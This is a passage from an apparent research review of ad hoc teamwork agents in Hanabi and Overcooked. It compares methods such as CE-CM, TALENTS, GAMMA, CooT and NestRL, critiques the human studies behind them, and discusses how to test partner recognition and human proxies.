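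One of the agents used Off-Belief Learning, which trains a player to interpret past moves as if a fixed random player had made them. Hints then carry little more than their literal meaning, so separate training runs tend to produce compatible agents. These agents played well with each other but poorly with agents from other algorithms, and they needed millions of samples to adapt. Agents trained by independent Q-learning, a simple method that treats the partner as part of the environment, adapted just as quickly in most cases. Nekoei and colleagues were not surprised by the slow adaptation, because none of the algorithms trained the agents to adapt quickly. Adaptation speed also depended heavily on settings such as the learning rate and the amount of stored experience.

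The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides a small sample of Hanabi games in advance and tests agents with bots that imitate human players and never change their behaviour.

Chirra and colleagues later tested agents with those imitation bots and with Will-Hanabi, a program that follows conventions used by human players. One Off-Belief Learning agent, which had trained with neither, averaged 19.7 points with the bots but only 5.2 with Will-Hanabi. A program written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 19.3 with the bots and 14.9 with Will-Hanabi. When the model also received a written description of the conventions, its programs scored 20.3 with Will-Hanabi, close to the 21.1 that Will-Hanabi scores with itself. Knowing the conventions in advance removes much of the need to infer them, so only the 14.9 is a result for ad hoc teamwork.

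### Estimating what a partner can do

A method that uses a model of the task to reason about its partner may not need a training pool. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* describes one such method, CE-CM (Capability Estimation via Contextual Models). It represents the partner as a list of abilities, such as chopping or carrying plates, each either present or absent. After each task, CE-CM samples 500 possible lists and plans how the team would have done the task under each one. It keeps the lists whose plans are close to what happened. If 40 of 50 kept lists include chopping, it estimates a 0.8 probability that the partner can chop and plans the next task accordingly.

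CE-CM's estimate of the partner carries over to new tasks because it describes the partner rather than the kitchen. But CE-CM needs a model of each task, the task's reward, and a complete list of relevant abilities. It also assumes that the partner knows what both agents can do and can correct the ego agent when their plans conflict.

In a simulated household with 20 possible abilities, CE-CM's estimates were almost perfect after five tasks. For a partner with few abilities, the share of the ego agent's actions that needed correction fell from about 75% to under 5%. For a more capable partner, it fell to just under 30%.

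Overcooked was harder for CE-CM. It learned about each partner from five combinations of layout and recipe, and afterwards it was wrong about 18% to 20% of the ten abilities. When it planned for the four remaining combinations, it assigned fewer impossible actions than an agent that assumed the partner could do everything. But for two of the three kinds of partner, the number of corrections barely changed. The researchers explain that many plans were equally good, so knowing the partner's abilities did not tell the ego agent which plan the partner would follow.

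The researchers also recorded 15 people playing 15 episodes each with a fixed assistant, with some of the players' abilities restricted. CE-CM usually kept fewer than ten of its sampled lists per task, because people rarely followed its calculated plan. This is at least a sign that the model doesn't fit the partner, whereas the two-type belief in the onion example only became more certain. An extended version, CE-CM-Div, compares the person's behaviour with up to 50 different plans for each list. It got 29%, 39% and 27% of abilities wrong for the three kinds of restriction, compared with 49%, 75% and 46% for CE-CM.

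CE-CM-Div was a clear improvement, but its estimates were still poor. Under two of the restrictions, the players lacked three of the ten abilities, so an agent that assumed they could do everything would have had an error of 0.30. CE-CM-Div's errors in those cases were 0.29 and 0.27. It made its estimates from the recordings afterwards, so the study did not test whether the estimates would have helped an agent work with those people.

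## Evidence from human partners

An embedding learned from artificial teammates may fail with people, even those whose strategies resemble the ones in the training pool. People act more slowly than programs and make careless mistakes, so the encoder receives a less regular history. People also adapt to the ego agent. In a cooking task, a person who notices that the ego agent always fetches plates may switch to onions, and the ego agent then observes a reaction to its own behaviour.

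In several studies, people playing Overcooked scored higher with adaptive agents than with the alternatives. It is harder to tell whether those agents did better because they recognised how each person was playing.

### The TALENTS study

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* reports a study with 119 people recruited online. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the Open, Hallway or Forced Coordination kitchen. Each person played three four-minute games there, one each with TALENTS, GAMMA and the plain best-response agent, in random order. None of the agents had trained on human data.

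The game runs at ten steps per second, but people usually manage only three or four actions per second, so the researchers slowed the agents to match. At full speed, an agent could have done most of the cooking itself, which might have hidden differences in how well the agents cooperated. The researchers note that the slower pace may have hindered the agents' long-term planning.

TALENTS earned significantly higher team scores than both GAMMA and the plain best-response agent (overall test: F(2,166) = 5.76, p = .003). Participants also rated TALENTS higher than the plain best-response agent for team fluency (F(2,122) = 4.31, p = .02) and trust (F(2,122) = 3.23, p = .04). The evidence that people preferred TALENTS to GAMMA is weaker, because the follow-up results given for these ratings cover only the plain best-response agent.

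The researchers excluded games by inactive players and survey answers from people who failed attention checks. In a standard analysis of three agents and three kitchens, the F statistic has 2(N − 3) error degrees of freedom, where N is the number of people with complete data. The reported values imply that N was 86 for the team scores and 64 for the ratings, so the ratings analysis left out almost half of the participants. If people gave up more often with a poor partner, excluding inactive players may have removed some of that agent's worst games.

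The comparison with GAMMA is the most informative, because both agents trained with generated partners but only TALENTS inferred its partner's cluster during play. But the two methods generated and selected training partners differently, so online inference may not explain the whole difference. The overall test combined the three kitchens, so it does not show whether TALENTS's weakness in Forced Coordination also appeared with human partners. Li and colleagues report identical statistics in the earlier version of the paper, so the two papers describe the same study.

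### What human recordings added to GAMMA

Liang and colleagues recruited 80 people to play one-minute games with nine kinds of agent, in random order. They played in Counter Circuit and in Multi-Strategy Counter, the kitchen with two kinds of soup. The table shows average team scores when the ego agent trained directly with each source of partners and when it trained with partners that GAMMA generated from that source.

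| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit: direct / GAMMA | Multi-Strategy Counter: direct / GAMMA |
|---|---|---|
| FCP pool | 26.2 / 57.9 | 34.4 / 65.4 |
| CoMeDi pool | 56.9 / 72.2 | 27.1 / 34.7 |
| MEP pool | 76.2 / 81.1 | 64.0 / 88.3 |
| Human recordings | 53.5 / 59.7 | 85.3 / 77.5 |
| MEP pool and human recordings | Not tested / 91.1 | Not tested / 93.1 |

GAMMA raised the score in seven of the eight direct comparisons, and six of those increases were statistically significant. With human recordings alone, it helped in Counter Circuit but not in the kitchen with two soups.

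Combining the recordings with the MEP pool produced the highest score in both kitchens. Adding the recordings raised GAMMA's score over training on the MEP pool alone by 10 points in Counter Circuit and about 5 in Multi-Strategy Counter. The smaller gain is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The scores in Liang and colleagues' table put the combined agent 20% and 9% ahead of the best agents trained without GAMMA, and the 9% lead was not significant. However, they write that it beat the strongest alternatives by 60% and 43%.

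Human data can also hurt performance, as an earlier round of testing with people showed. GAMMA scored 77.8 and 74.4 in the two kitchens when it used only an FCP pool. Fine-tuning the decoder on human recordings raised these scores to 82.8 and 103.8. Fine-tuning the encoder as well raised the first score to 91.8 but cut the second to 34.1. Liang and colleagues think the full model overfitted to a very small set of recordings.

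This study mainly tested ways of producing training partners. The ego agents had recurrent memory but no teammate embedding. One participant believed an agent had learned to leave onions on the counter by watching the participant do it, but an agent that had already learned this habit in training could have given the same impression.

People also improved as they played more games, and about half described themselves as Overcooked novices. The random order stopped this improvement from systematically favouring any agent, but a score that rises during a human study may still reflect the person's learning rather than the agent's adaptation.

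### Adapting to a person over several rounds

In the human study for *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025), 36 people had more time with each agent, playing eight consecutive rounds with each of four agents in Coordination Ring. CooT is a transformer that reads up to five past games with a partner and predicts the action that the best response to that partner would take. It builds on the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which barely improved during play in ICRL4AHT.

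The table compares the results with scores from the same kitchen when agents were paired with held-out artificial partners. HSP trains a recurrent agent with partners that have hidden preferences, such as disliking picking up dishes. The imitation agent copies best responses to such partners.

| Agent | Score with artificial partners | Score with people | Adaptivity rating from people | People who chose it as best |
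|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 | 3.1 | 18 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 53.0 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Imitation | 26.2 | 51.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 40.5 | 2.2 | 5 |

CooT had the highest average score with people, but Wang and colleagues report no significance test for its lead. The comparison with the imitation agent is useful because both agents learned to copy best responses, but only CooT could use earlier rounds with the same person. The two agents also used different kinds of network, so the earlier rounds may not explain the whole gap. The averages combine all eight rounds, so they don't show whether CooT improved from one round to the next.

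*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) focuses on partners who also adapt to the agent. In its version of Overcooked, two cooks must settle on one of three recipes without talking. An ego agent trained with fixed partners can learn to wait until its partner's choice is clear, so if a human partner also waits, neither cook starts.

The researchers first train partner agents to adapt to hand-designed cooks that each stick to a recipe. They then freeze these partners' weights and train the ego agent with them. The partners still respond to what the ego agent does during a game, but they can't develop a private convention with it, which agents trained together often do.

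In simulation, agents trained with fixed partners succeeded about 95% of the time with fixed partners and 35% to 63% of the time with held-out adaptive partners. Nested training raised the latter range to 68% to 92%, and LIAM's rate rose from 50% to 70%. The same training procedure produced both the test partners and the nested agents' training partners, which probably made the gains larger.

Twenty-five people played two rounds of five 40-second episodes with each of two agents, NestRL and PACE. The teams delivered a dish in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = .024). Success increased over the five episodes with NestRL but stayed roughly flat with PACE, a significant difference in trend (p = .008). People also rated NestRL more adaptive, at 4.42 out of 7 compared with 2.56 for PACE.

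PACE already tries to identify its partner, so the result does not show that identifying a partner works better than not trying to. The human study also compared NestRL with a version of PACE trained in the original way. In simulation, nested training raised PACE's success rate from 56% to 83%, close to NestRL's 82%, although the two faced different sets of partners. Training with adaptive partners may therefore explain much of NestRL's advantage with people.

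The success rate may also have risen because people learned to follow NestRL. With adaptive artificial partners that could cook every recipe, NestRL committed to a recipe first in about 80% of episodes, and its partner usually followed. If it led people in the same way, results could have improved as they learned to follow, even if NestRL recognised nothing about them.

NestRL used evidence from its partner in a harder simulation, where each partner could cook only some of the recipes. It picked up an ingredient and held it while the partner reacted. In 61% of the cases where the ingredient did not suit the partner, NestRL switched to one that did. The team succeeded in 21% of the episodes with a switch and in none of those without one. Biswas and colleagues did not test this version with people.

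### Isolating the effect of recognition

These studies compare whole systems that differ in their training partners, networks and learning methods. A more direct test would use one trained policy and change only the embedding it receives. The policy would get the embedding inferred from the current person, a fixed embedding chosen in advance, or, in a shuffled condition, embeddings recorded from someone else at the same point in an earlier game. The shuffled embeddings would change over time much as real ones do, but would carry no information about the current person.

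Shuffling embeddings can overstate the benefit of adapting to each partner. Suppose a team scores 100 with the correct embedding, 90 with the best fixed embedding and 70 with a shuffled one. The 30-point drop from shuffling shows that the policy relies on its embedding, but adapting to each partner gains only 10 points over using one embedding for everyone. The other 20 points are lost because the shuffled embedding gives the policy wrong information. Shuffling may also remove useful information about the kitchen, because an embedding like LIAM's can describe parts of the environment as well as the teammate.

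Researchers would have to run this test with people in live games. A different embedding changes what the agent does, and people respond by changing what they do, so researchers can't use old recordings to work out what would have happened. Participants shouldn't know which condition they are in, and the order of conditions should be random.

*PECAN* (Lou, Guo and colleagues, 2023) ran a test similar to the shuffled control. Its ego agent classifies its partner's skill as low, medium or high, and the same policy scored much lower when it received the wrong context. This is good evidence that the policy used the classification, but as with shuffling, a wrong label can mislead the policy. Removing the classifier also lowered scores when the partner was an imitation of a human player. The single-cluster version of TALENTS is closer to the fixed-embedding control, but the researchers trained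 it separately and tested it only with artificial partners.

A controlled test of recognition may need many more people than a comparison of whole systems. In the NestRL study, the average difference in deliveries was 0.48 times the standard deviation of that difference across participants. Detecting an effect of this size with 80% probability takes about 34 people. If recognition accounted for half the effect and the difference varied just as much across participants, researchers would need about 136 people.

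### Proxies trained on human data

Testing with people is slow and expensive, and studies are hard to repeat exactly. A cheaper option is a human proxy, a program trained to play like people. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* built proxies for Hanabi from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on a website for enthusiasts. They first learned to predict the players' moves. Pure imitation often fails in situations missing from the recordings, so the researchers then trained the proxies by self-play to minimise

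$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{\text{RL}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{imitation}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{proxy}}\big)$$

The first term rewards good scores, and the second penalises the proxy for departing from the imitation policy. A larger λ keeps the proxy closer to the recorded play, but also preserves more of the imitation policy's weaknesses in unfamiliar situations.

Each submitted agent plays 1,000 games with the proxies. The researchers keep the proxies on their own server and require teams to register experiments in advance, which makes it harder to tailor an agent to the test. But the recorded players all used one family of conventions, so the proxies may be a poor guide to how an agent would do with beginners.

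An agent can also learn to exploit a proxy's quirks. In Liang and colleagues' tests with a held-out imitation player, GAMMA with human recordings did not reach a better final score in Counter Circuit than an agent trained directly with an imitation player. But with people in the same kitchen, GAMMA scored 91.1 and the other agent 53.5. Scores with held-out agents trained by reinforcement learning can also be misleading. In the CooT study, HSP had the highest average of the four agents with such partners and the lowest with people.

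The Hanabi proxies can respond to unexpected moves because they keep a memory of the current game, but their weights don't change between games. A person who played 1,000 games with the same agent would probably learn its habits and might start to rely on them. A test with these proxies therefore measures how well the agent fits in with human-style play, but not how the partnership develops over many games.

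Adaptive artificial partners like those in the NestRL experiments could fill part of this gap. However, the way they adapt is an assumption, and Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people may adapt differently. Recordings of people playing repeatedly with adaptive agents would be a better basis for such partners, because games between two people don't show how either would react to an artificial teammate.
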